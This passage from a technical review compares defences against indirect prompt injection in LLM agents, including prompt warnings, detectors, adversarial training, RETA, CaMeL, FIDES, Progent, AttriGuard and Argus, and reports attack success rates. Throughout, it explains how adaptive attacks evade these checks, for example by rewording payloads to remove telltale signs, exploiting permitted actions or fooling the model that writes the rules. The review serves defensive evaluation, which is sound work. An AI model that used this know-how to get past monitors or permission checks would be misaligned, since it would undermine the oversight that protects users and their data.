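- where the payload stood in the agent's work;
- how many of the legitimate tasks required the agent to act on what it read;
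- how the harmless documents were chosen, and how common attacks are where the agent will work;
- what decided that an attack had succeeded, how often that method was wrong, and how often it reported success with no attack present;
- how much the results changed when the tester repeated the whole search.

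## Judging defences that work on the text or the model

Some defences are meant to stop the model from obeying the payload without changing the agent's tools or permissions. A developer can add warnings to the prompt, rewrite or screen what the tools return, or train the model. Each defence relies on an assumption about how an injection looks or works, and most failures come from attacks that don't fit that assumption.

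### Warnings, markers and paraphrasing

A warning tells the model to treat whatever a tool returns as material to work on and not to follow instructions in it. A developer can add one with almost no effort, even when another company trained the model. Spotlighting's markers and Prompt Sandwiching's repeated request serve the same purpose through the layout of the prompt.

These defences work only if the model gives the developer's words more weight than the attacker's. Probing experiments by Ye and colleagues give reason to doubt that it will, because the models they studied represented text that sounded like a user as user text, even inside tool-output markers. The attacker may not need to know about the warning, because if the payload reads like a legitimate part of the task, the model may not connect it with the instructions the warning described.

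In a paraphrasing defence, a language model rewrites the tool's output before the agent reads it. Rewriting is likely to ruin a string of odd tokens found by an automated search, because such a string usually works only in its exact form. A request in plain language is more likely to survive, because a faithful paraphrase keeps its meaning. The defence is therefore suited to attacks that depend on exact wording. It also takes an extra model call for each document and can damage material whose exact form matters, such as code, account numbers and web addresses.

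### Detectors

Detectors such as PromptGuard and PIGuard are separate models that label each tool output as clean or suspicious before it reaches the agent. They are trained on known injections, so they work best on attacks that resemble them. A perplexity filter relies on the narrower assumption that the payload will read unnaturally.

Data Sentinel and MELON, described earlier, look instead for signs that a model has obeyed the injected text. Data Sentinel checks whether the model fails to repeat a secret word, and MELON checks whether it makes a tool call even without the user's request. Neither depends on known phrasing, but both assume that obeying an injection leaves a visible sign. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* that an attacker can reword a payload to remove the sign while keeping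 its effect.

### Training the model

A developer with access to the weights can train the model on examples that contain injected instructions, and reward it for completing the user's task and ignoring the attacker's. SecAlign trains models this way. In adversarial training, the examples come from attacks that succeeded against the model or an earlier version of it. A company that rents a closed model usually has to rely on the vendor for this kind of training.

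Training protects against new attacks only if the model learns something more general than the examples. In a pilot experiment, He et al. trained Qwen3-4B on standard injections and payloads from an automated attacker. The attacker had settled on variations of two templates, and the model seems to have learned to resist mainly those. The success rate of one family of attacks left out of the training rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

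### Eight defences on Gemini 2.0

Shi and colleagues tested eight defences of these kinds on Gemini 2.0, including warnings, paraphrasing and several detectors. They tested each defence against the TAP, Actor-Critic and Beam Search attacks described earlier. For each pairing, they first tried payloads found on the undefended model (a static attack), then repeated the search with the defence in place (an adaptive attack). The adaptive attack succeeded at least as often as the static one in 16 of the 24 pairings.

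In the remaining eight combinations, including two of the perplexity-filter results described earlier, adapting made the attack less effective. In those cases the defender still has to plan for the older payload.

The count of 16 out of 24 is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If adapting made no difference on average, 16 or more of 24 independent comparisons would still favour the attacker about 8% of the time, and the 16 include ties. The count is a good reason to run both kinds of test, but it doesn't show that a fresh search will usually find a better attack.

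A classifier built around the user's instruction did much better than the other defences, keeping the attack success rate between 0% and 3%. An attacker who plants text in an email cannot change what the user asked for, so a check that starts from the user's request has a more reliable reference than one that looks only at the retrieved text.

The test scenario also suited this classifier. All 24 combinations used the same attack goal, copying the user's passport number into a calendar event. Hardly anyone asks an assistant to do that, so the harmful action was easy to distinguish from the user's task. A fraudulent payment would be harder to recognise if the user had told the agent to follow an invoice's payment instructions. The low rates are good evidence for cases where the attacker's goal is far from the user's, but much weaker evidence for cases where the two are similar.

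### Gemini 2.5 after adversarial training

Google trained Gemini 2.5 to carry on with the user's request when the retrieved text contained an attack. In a static test, which used the same payloads before and after the training, their success rate fell from 92% to 18%. But a new adaptive attack that Shi and colleagues ran against the trained model succeeded 94.6% of the time in one scenario.

They then added a warning to the prompt, and the attack success rate in that scenario fell to 6.2%. A warning may help more when a model has already been trained to ignore injections, because it can trigger the behaviour the model learned. At 6.2%, a universal payload sent to 1,000 users in similar conversations would still work on about 62 of them, compared with 946 without the warning.

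Other such pairings may not bring the same gain. The search by Nasr and colleagues broke a similar pairing, Spotlighting with Meta SecAlign, in almost every scenario. The two results don't contradict each other, because they involve different models, prompts and attacks. But a single scenario is too little evidence to judge how well training and warnings work together.

### Why training stops token noise more easily than fluent text

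The training weakened random-token attacks more than fluent ones. One likely reason is that these random strings depend on quirks of a particular set of weights. Training changes the weights, so a string tuned to the old model may stop working even if the new model has learned nothing about injections. GCG payloads also transfer poorly between model families, which fits this explanation.

Random tokens also give the model an easy cue. They rarely appear in legitimate emails, so the model can learn to distrust requests next to them with little loss of usefulness. Fluent payloads lack such a cue because they offer a reason or claim some authority, as legitimate requests do. A model that learned to distrust every well-argued request in a document would fail many tasks its users care about.

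Google argues that its training forces attackers to use methods that are easier to identify or need more resources. It is plausible that attackers need more resources, but those who switch from token noise to fluent prose are probably not easier to identify, because prose is harder for a filter to catch. Anyone assessing a trained model should ask for separate results on fluent attacks, since a large improvement on token noise could raise the average over all attack types and hide a weakness to fluent ones.

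### Checking each action against the user's task

Most of the defences above judge whether text looks or behaves like an injection. He et al. argue that this is the wrong thing to judge, because the attacker controls the text and can keep changing it. Their defence, RETA, trains the agent to check whether its next action follows from the user's task. Task Shield, described earlier, applies a similar check to tool calls, but RETA builds the check into the agent's reasoning.

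Before each action, the agent first identifies in writing any text in the latest tool output meant to divert it from the user's task, then writes whether the user's request alone justifies the tool calls it is planning. In the email example from the beginning, the user wanted a summary of the morning's messages. That request justifies fetching the mail but not forwarding a confidential message to an outside address, however the attacker phrases the instruction.

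Training has two stages. In the first, an attacking model writes payloads against an undefended copy of the agent, and the software saves the ones that work. To prevent the repetition seen in the pilot experiment, the attacking model also earns a reward for variety. A second language model describes the strategy behind each payload, and the software compares it with a library of known strategies. The more of the strategy is missing from the library, the larger the reward.

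In the second stage, the agent trains on the saved attacks. It earns rewards for not carrying out the attacker's task, for completing the user's task, and for reasoning that includes both judgements. The reward for reasoning counts for less than the other two, so an agent can't score well by describing an attack correctly and then obeying it.

The reasoning appears to help. In an experiment with simpler training on Qwen3-4B, adding it cut the success rate of unfamiliar static attacks from 19.6% to 4.2%. An adaptive search still succeeded in 27.5% of cases, compared with 40.0% without the reasoning. The share of ordinary tasks the agent completed also rose from 49.5% to 54.6%.

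### Results for RETA

He and colleagues tested RETA on two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, and compared it with seven other defences. They trained it on tasks from AgentDyn and tested it on AgentDojo. The static test had 420 cases. For the adaptive test, they chose 40 cases for each model in which the undefended agent was already vulnerable, and ran six black-box attacks on each. The table gives average attack success rates, and the last column gives the share of 97 ordinary tasks that the agent completed with no attack.

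| Defence | Static, Qwen3-4B | Adaptive, Qwen3-4B | Adaptive, Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary tasks completed, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% | 14.2% | 61.9% |
| Spotlighting | 29.1% | 28.3% | 12.5% | 57.7% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 17.1% | 16.3% | 7.1% | 60.8% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 27.9% | 13.8% | 63.9% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% | 18.8% | 63.9% |
| Data Sentinel | 23.4% | 27.9% | 16.7% | 57.7% |
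| MELON | 3.9% | 20.8% | 14.6% | 54.6% |
| Meta SecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% | 5.0% | 64.9% |
| RETA | 2.9% | 2.9% | 3.8% | 60.8% |

PIGuard was second only to RETA on Qwen3-4B in the static test, but it was no better than no defence in the adaptive test. Prompt Sandwiching, which only repeats a sentence, halved the attack success rate in both tests. But the search by Nasr and colleagues nearly always broke this defence on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the benefit may not last against a more persistent attacker.

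RETA had the lowest success rate in every column, but the adaptive figures are based on few successes. Six attacks were each tried on 40 cases, giving 240 attempts per model. On Qwen3-4B, seven attempts succeeded against RETA and 30 against Meta SecAlign, a clear difference. On Llama-3.1-8B, the counts were nine and 12, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The attacks were not very strong. They succeeded only 32.1% of the time against an undefended Qwen3-4B, even though the cases were chosen for their vulnerability. The attack that RETA had most trouble stopping, a genetic search that evolves payloads over many rounds, is more informative. It succeeded in 23 of the 40 cases with no defence and in three with RETA. None of the six attacks used the model's weights, although both models are open and a real attacker could download the weights.

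Successful attacks on Qwen3-4B took a median of 19 rounds against RETA and 11 against Meta SecAlign. The RETA median comes from only seven successes, and what counts as a round differs between attacks, so the gap may not mean that RETA makes attacks require more effort.

RETA had a mixed effect on user tasks. With no attack, the Qwen agent completed 59 of the 97 tasks with RETA and 60 without a defence, while the Llama agent completed 44 with RETA and 47 without a defence. Under static attack, RETA completed more user tasks than any other defence on both models. Under adaptive attack on Qwen3-4B, it completed the fewest, 55.8%, compared with 69.2% for Meta SecAlign. He et al. count a user task as complete even if the attack also succeeded, so these percentages are not comparable with AgentDojo's stricter measure of utility under attack.

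Among the failures, He and colleagues found two recurring problems. Sometimes the agent recognised an instruction as untrustworthy but carried it out anyway. The training rewarded the outcome of the whole run without checking that each action matched the reasoning before it. In other cases the agent refused to use tool output that the user's task required, so it blocked the attack but also abandoned the task.

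The second problem could be worse on the context-dependent tasks described earlier, where the user's request alone does not determine the right action. AgentDojo has few such tasks. AgentDyn has more, but He and colleagues used it for training. A buyer whose agents often follow instructions in documents should test RETA on such tasks before relying on these results.

RETA did transfer to some unfamiliar tasks. On two other sets of tests, with different tools and scoring, static attacks on Qwen3-4B with RETA succeeded 9.1% and 0.1% of the time, compared with 16.2% and 4.2% for Meta SecAlign. All the tests covered single sessions, so they do not show how well RETA would work against an attacker who can influence an agent's memory or plant text over several days. The extra reasoning also makes the agent slower and uses more tokens.

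### Anthropic's figures

Developers report figures for much stronger models than these, and the figures usually reflect the combined effect of training and other protections. The tests differ between companies, so a lower percentage from one company does not mean its model is safer than another's.

The setting can affect an attack's success more than the model does, so a result from one setting can mislead a buyer. VentureBeat reported results from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts, even without added safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its screen, with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

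The browser and coding results discussed earlier come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. In the coding test, the attacker broke about a third of scenarios within 200 attempts when the model had no added safeguards. The attacker had practised on the scenarios beforehand, so this result doesn't show that Opus 5 is weaker than Opus 4.6, for which the figure was 0%.

Different tests can also give conflicting results for the same model. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, had the best result so far on an external prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan. In Anthropic's own coding and computer-use safety tests, it scored between two earlier models. A reader who saw only one of these results could conclude that Anthropic had made a large advance or that little had changed, depending on which one they saw.

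These results describe older models. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026). The new system card has a section on prompt injection in agents. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists that section among the topics of a detailed review.

### OpenAI's and Google's figures

OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, an attacking model that it trained by self-play. In August 2026, indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% on GPT-5.6 Terra and 2.94% on GPT-5.6 Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. These rates are averages over attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in a real product. GPT-Red is better prepared than most outside attackers would be, because OpenAI built and trained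 it for this purpose.

OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks, so 2.87% succeeded (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). By the formula for repeated attempts, ten independent tries at that rate would succeed at least once in up to 25% of scenarios.

GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, which come from the user, but its failure rate for indirect attacks was nearly 300 times as high. A vendor that advertises 99.99% resistance to "prompt injection" may be quoting the direct figure, which is little help in judging an agent that reads strangers' emails.

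OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is significantly more resistant to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. A buyer would need the attack success rate and the number of attempts to judge the size of the improvement. GPT-6.2 Astra has since replaced GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's flagship.

Google's most detailed figures are for Gemini 2.5. The 94.6% and 6.2% measure the model without the protections Google adds in its products, such as classifiers, extra security reminders, removing suspicious links, and asking the user for confirmation. Google also continually looks for new attacks and updates its defences for Workspace, its office software. A user of Gmail's assistant therefore faces a different level of risk from a developer who builds an agent directly on the model.

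Outside tests provide some evidence about Gemini 4. The agent-swarm study described earlier had some success against Gemini 4 Argon. PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks, is the only known benchmark with successful attacks on a sister model, Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells security services and has an interest in finding weaknesses, but a confirmed success is still evidence that the model is not immune.

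### Matching the defence to the attacker

The table below summarises how each defence performed against different attackers. Copying an existing payload takes the least effort and requires no knowledge of the defence. The last column combines budget and knowledge because, in most tests of determined attackers, the attackers had both a large budget and some information about how the defence responded.

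| Defence | Cheap attack with copied payloads | Token noise | Fluent payloads | Costly attack adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings and markers | Stops some | Little evidence | Stops some on small models | Fails in most tests |
| Paraphrasing | Depends on how much the payload relies on exact wording | Probably stops most | Weak, because the meaning survives | Failed in over half of cases on small models |
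| Perplexity filter | Stops only unnatural text | Stops most, but the best payloads can pass | Mostly fails | Fails |
| Detector trained on known injections | The best stop nearly all | Fails if the attacker prepares the string against it | Often fails on new wording | Fails in many cases; strong models still resist some attacks |
| Adversarial training | Stops most | Stops more than it does of fluent text | Stops some | Failed in up to 94.6% of cases on Gemini 2.5 |
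| Adversarial training with a warning | Stops most | Probably stops most | Promising, from one scenario | 6.2% success in one Gemini 2.5 scenario; a similar pairing failed elsewhere |
| Classifier based on the user's instruction | Stopped nearly all in one scenario | Stopped nearly all in one scenario | Stopped nearly all in one scenario | 0–3% success in one scenario with an obvious harmful action |
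| Task-alignment reasoning (RETA) | Stops nearly all on two small models | Little evidence | Stops most on two small models | Stops most black-box attacks with modest budgets; no evidence for white-box attacks |

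## Judging defences that limit the agent's actions

Designers of action-limiting defences assume that some payloads will succeed in manipulating the model. They put ordinary software between the model and its tools to block the harmful actions it attempts. Narisetty and colleagues call prompt injection in an agent an authorisation problem. On this view, the defender has to control what the agent may do, regardless of the model's input.

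An attacker cannot use fluent wording or access to gradients to change a rule that forbids email to outside addresses. The attacker needs a harmful action that the rules still permit, or some other way to change the rules. Wording still matters when a defence uses a language model to write rules or judge tool calls, as several do.

### Separating the plan from untrusted data

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published CaMeL in 2025. According to *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026), a CaMeL agent plans its steps, and how data should move between them, from the user's request alone. It writes this plan as a short program before reading any outside text. A special interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks those records at every tool call. An email can therefore supply the text of a summary but cannot add a step to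 the plan.

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with OpenAI's o3, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. They also report that no injection covered by CaMeL's threat model succeeded, and that CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger drop in task completion with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 57.6% without CaMeL to 38.0% with it. In its tests under attack, tasks took an average of 165 seconds with CaMeL and 11 seconds without it.

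### Labels that follow the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that attaches two labels to each piece of data. One label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists who may read it. Combined data takes on the restrictions of all its sources. For example, if Ann, Bo and Cy may read one document and Bo, Cy and Di may read another, only Bo and Cy may read a text that draws on both.

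FIDES checks these labels before a tool call runs. It allows a call with real consequences only if untrusted text did not influence the decision to make it. It allows a call that sends data only if every recipient is permitted to read that data.

With these rules alone, reading one stranger's email would make the whole conversation untrusted and block most later actions. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted text under a variable name and showing the planning model only the name. Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The planning model fetches the emails without seeing their contents and asks a separate model, which has no tools, to summarise them. The planning model then sends the stored summary to the colleague named in the request. An injected command in one of the emails reaches only the model without tools.

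Some tasks require the planner to learn something from the emails, such as whether one of them proposes a meeting. FIDES can restrict the separate model's answer to yes or no. An attacker might still force the wrong answer but cannot use it to pass instructions to the planner.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and 21 times when FIDES hid untrusted text but did not enforce its rules. When FIDES did both, AgentDojo's checker counted three successes, but the researchers inspected and rejected all three. They had labelled every field used in an AgentDojo attack as untrusted, so the test shows that the rules work when the labels are right, but not how hard it is to label a real company's data.

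The 8% gain in completed tasks that Costa and colleagues report for FIDES is relative to a basic agent under the same rules, not an agent with no rules. Averaged across the four workplaces, FIDES completed about 50% of tasks, compared with 42% for the basic agent and 84% for the agent with no rules. Stronger models narrow the gap. In the travel tasks, FIDES completed 41% with GPT-4o and 68% with OpenAI's o1.

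### Rules on tool permissions

In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) describe a system that checks each tool call against a list of rules. A rule can allow a tool only with certain details, such as a particular recipient, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A logic solver then checks whether a change would allow any new call. If so, the change needs approval; otherwise, Progent applies it automatically.

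The table follows an example from *Progent*, in which a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in a colleague's email. At the start, the rules only allow the agent to search for that email.

| Step | What the agent does | What Progent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds the email, which asks for a summary of recent mail on Slack | Requests approval to add tools for reading mail, looking up Slack details and posting to Slack |
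| 2 | Looks up the user's Slack name | Limits Slack messages to that name, with no approval needed |
| 3 | Reads 20 recent emails, one of which contains an injected command to forward the inbox to a stranger | Adds no permission to send email |
| 4 | Tries to email the inbox to the stranger | Blocks the call and returns an error |
| 5 | Posts the summary to Slack | Allows the call |

The injected command might also cause the model that writes the rules to propose allowing email at step 3. The solver would flag this as a new permission and request approval. The protection would then depend on the person reviewing the request, who has already approved new permissions at step 1 because of something in an email.

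On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. The simulated user approved every request for new permissions, so the low rate must have come from the rules the model wrote rather than from user approval. The initial rules alone reduced the rate to 2.5%. Only 6% of the proposed changes needed approval, which suggests that a real user would not be interrupted constantly on tasks like these.

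### Checking what caused a tool call

AttriGuard, published in March 2026, tests whether a proposed tool call depends on commands in the text the agent has read. It runs the model a second time with weakened versions of the tool outputs. For example, another language model rewrites direct orders as third-person statements while trying to keep the facts. The second run keeps the same past actions and, unlike in MELON, the user's request. If it proposes the same call, AttriGuard lets the call through. If the tool matches but the details differ, a judge model decides whether the call fits the user's task.

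He, Zhu and colleagues tested the defence against four static attacks on four models in AgentDojo, and none succeeded. This result excludes 62 of 944 cases, in which the attack only changed the agent's text or the user had left the decision to a document the attacker could edit. With no attack, the agent completed more tasks with the defence than without it on Gemini 2.5 Flash (67.4% versus 57.6%), but fewer on Llama 3.3 70B (54.4% versus 59.8%). Tasks took about three times as long with the defence.

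AttriGuard was also tested against an adaptive attack on 61 cases, in which the attacker had full knowledge of the defence and up to 200 queries per case. The attack succeeded in four cases on Gemini (6.6%) and six on Llama (9.8%). The same attack broke MELON in 82.0% of cases on Gemini. Raising the limit to 500 queries did not help the attacker against AttriGuard. But the adaptive test used a stricter setting than the main tests, so the low attack success rates and the utility figures come from slightly different configurations of the defence. In an experiment on GPT-4.1-mini, the stricter setting reduced completed tasks from 70.6% to 67.6%.

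All the successful adaptive attacks had the same goal, to make the agent visit a certain web page. The agent could plausibly have visited the page to help the user, so the payload needed no command for AttriGuard to weaken. A goal that resembles the user's task is therefore a greater threat to this defence than unusually persuasive wording.

### Enforcement in the operating system

When an agent opens a file or connects to a server, the request passes through the kernel, the core of the operating system. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence at this level, called Argus. The *ARGUS* paper that introduced the AgentLure tests is separate work.

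Argus attaches to an existing agent on Linux without changes to the agent's code. It derives permissions for files and servers from the user's request, and holds risky operations, such as sending data or deleting older files, until it has checked them. It also tracks which programs have read passwords or keys. Argus uses GPT-4.1-mini to judge cases that its fixed rules do not settle. It stops only the offending program, so the agent can continue with the task.

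Kashyap and colleagues built a benchmark with 126 attack scenarios and 43 harmless ones, in which the agent runs real commands. They ran each scenario five times and counted an attack as successful if it worked in any run.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Argus | Harmless scenarios flagged | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, Argus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 0.0% | 98.4% | 98.2% |
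| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% | 100.0% | 98.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% | 98.4% | 97.6% |

Argus did best against attacks that ran an attacker's commands. It did worse when the attack used ordinary file reads, searches or web requests, which look much the same at the kernel level whether the user or an attacker wanted them. On GPT-5.1, attacks through search results still succeeded in 80% of scenarios.

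There is little evidence of how well Argus withstands adaptive attackers. Six scenarios tested Argus's own rules. On every model except Claude Opus 4.7, attacks succeeded in three of the six with Argus running, no fewer than without it. In another 15 scenarios, attacks tried to shut Argus down, and all of them failed.

Kashyap and colleagues also tested CaMeL on GPT-5.1, where it stopped 54.8% of attacks and the agent still completed 77.0% of tasks. Argus stopped 61.1% of attacks. In 15 of the 126 scenarios, the malicious instruction is in the user's own request, which both systems trust, so those scenarios are a poor test of defences against indirect injection.

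The only overhead the paper reports is the 21 milliseconds it takes to attach Argus to the agent. This excludes the delay while Argus holds an operation and waits for GPT-4.1-mini to respond.

### The June 2026 review

Narisetty and colleagues compared seven defences that work outside the model, including CaMeL, FIDES and Progent. All seven control the agent's actions, but four only partly protect confidential data, and most handle indirect leaks poorly. For instance, an outsider might learn a secret from which tools the agent calls, even if the agent never sends the secret. Progent can be added to an existing agent, whereas CaMeL and FIDES require developers to rebuild it.

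Their main warning is that the near-zero attack success rates for these defences come mostly from static tests, as the rates for detectors and trained models once did. In one exception, Progent's designers attacked the model that writes its rules and reported success rates of roughly 0.5–4.2%. Another exception is the AutoDojo tests described earlier, which included CaMeL and Progent.

The review includes an adaptive test of Progent on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo workplaces. The attack was designed to make the rule-writing model treat the harmful action as a normal part of the task.

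| Workplace | No defence, static attack | Progent, static attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack may have done worse because its softer wording also persuaded the agent less. The Workspace results provide no evidence about Progent, since the model ignored the injections there even without a defence. Narisetty and colleagues did not try a white-box attack or an attack that used only permitted tools, so the result is a weak test of what a skilled attacker could do. They work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools based on this approach.

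With Progent, the agent also completed fewer user tasks under static attack in this test (27.1%, compared with 45.2% without a defence), and it needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

### Where defences fail

In November 2025, Ji, Wang and colleagues surveyed defences of all kinds in *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks*. They classify each defence by its technique, when it acts, whether it needs access to the model's internals, whether its decisions follow fixed rules or probabilities, and how much human work it requires. The six techniques are detection, prompt engineering, fine-tuning, system design, runtime checking and policy enforcement. CaMeL and FIDES use system design, and Progent uses policy enforcement.

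The survey traces failures to six causes:

- loose control over which tools the agent can use;
- loose control over the details of a tool call;
- incomplete isolation of malicious text;
- mistakes by models that check or detect attacks;
- security policies with gaps;
- fine-tuned models that do not generalise to new attacks.

Only the last weakness is specific to training the model. The others can all affect a defence that limits actions, so an evaluator can use them as a checklist. Ji and colleagues designed three adaptive attacks that exploit these weaknesses. One took advantage of loose control over tools and their details, and raised the attack success rate up to fourfold against some defences.

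### Lost utility

A plan made in advance works badly when the agent has to discover the next step as it goes. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) contains 60 tasks of this kind. On GPT-4o, the agent completed 53.3% of them with no defence and 6.7% with Progent. Across four models, it completed between 3% and 25% with Progent. With CaMeL it completed none on any model, so CaMeL's attack success rate of zero is no evidence of useful protection here.

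Li and colleagues attribute CaMeL's failure to its fixed plan. Progent had trouble assigning the right permissions across a larger set of tools, and its errors accumulated until it blocked almost every useful tool. DRIFT, which starts with a plan but can revise it, completed 30.0% of tasks with GPT-4o. Some of the same researchers designed DRIFT, so they had a stake in the result.

A defender of CaMeL can reply that AgentDyn consists entirely of the tasks that are hardest for CaMeL. Li and colleagues count only six such tasks among AgentDojo's 97. When *DRIFT* (2025) tested CaMeL on six open-ended AgentDojo tasks, CaMeL completed none, but it can still do well on the rest. Agents in AgentDyn were also told not to ask the user for confirmation, so the benchmark does not measure how many tasks a system could complete with occasional approval. A company choosing such a defence should therefore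 first work out how many of its tasks it can plan in advance.

### The work of writing policies

These defences need someone to decide which data to trust and which actions to allow. Ma and colleagues left CaMeL out of their AgentDyn tests because it would have needed extensive policies for each set of tasks. Trust labels can also be wrong from the start, for example if a user pastes a stranger's text into a request. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted.

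Progent reduces this work by having a model write the rules, but that gives an attacker another model to fool. A company can limit the damage by adding a few permanent rules of its own, such as a ban on payments to new accounts. Progent applies these first, and task-specific rules cannot override them.

### Harm through permitted actions

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice, and an attacker has changed the account number on it. The agent needs the payment tool, so a rule that only controls access to tools won't stop the attack. Shi, He and colleagues state that Progent does not cover attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. The product-listing attack described earlier is one of these, because the user asked the agent to recommend a product.

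Labels can help by requiring the account number to come from a trusted source. But this would also block payment of a genuine invoice that arrived by email, unless the user approved it, and users who see many approval requests may stop reading them. Narisetty and colleagues consider the deepest open problem for these defences to be tasks in which untrusted text has to determine an important action.

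### False information in the answer

An attacker may want only to mislead the user. In the FIDES example, an injected email could make the separate model return an empty or false summary, and the planner would send it on. FIDES could require the message to be trusted, but the agent could then never send a summary of a stranger's email. Attacks that only change the agent's text are also outside the scope of CaMeL, Progent and AttriGuard. Defences that work on the text or the model are still useful against these attacks, and a developer can combine them with defences that limit the agent's actions.

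### What is proved and what is measured

| Defence | Guarantee | What it depends on | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Outside text cannot change the plan, and policies control where data goes | A trustworthy request, sound policies and a correct interpreter | Indirect leaks; false text |
| FIDES | Secret data cannot flow directly to places an outsider can see | Correct labels; a model that always gives the same output for the same input | Leaks through the choice or timing of actions |
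| Progent | The set of permitted calls cannot grow without approval | Careful approval and sound first rules | Harm through permitted calls; false text |
| AttriGuard | None | – | Its designers say it is not provably robust |
| Argus | No formal proof | – | Attacks that use only authorised operations |

FIDES guarantees that, for any given sequence of actions, changing the secret data cannot change what the agent writes to places an outsider can see. But secret data can still affect which actions the agent takes, and an outsider might learn something from that. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee that would cover such leaks. Under it, an agent that had read anything secret could, in effect, no longer use a tool that writes where outsiders can see.

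CaMeL's designers demonstrated two indirect leaks, one of which uses errors that an attacker triggers on purpose. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, however, calls CaMeL's security provable. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that strong guarantees about data flow are difficult because CaMeL writes its plans in restricted Python, where, among other problems, errors can change which steps run.

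Progent's guarantee limits changes to the rules, but it does not show that the initial rules were strict enough. If the user approves everything, the guarantee no longer limits the agent. The attack success rates measured for all five defences apply only to the attacks, models and tasks in each test.

The proof for FIDES also assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy, as does the survey by Ji and colleagues, so neither covers tool poisoning.
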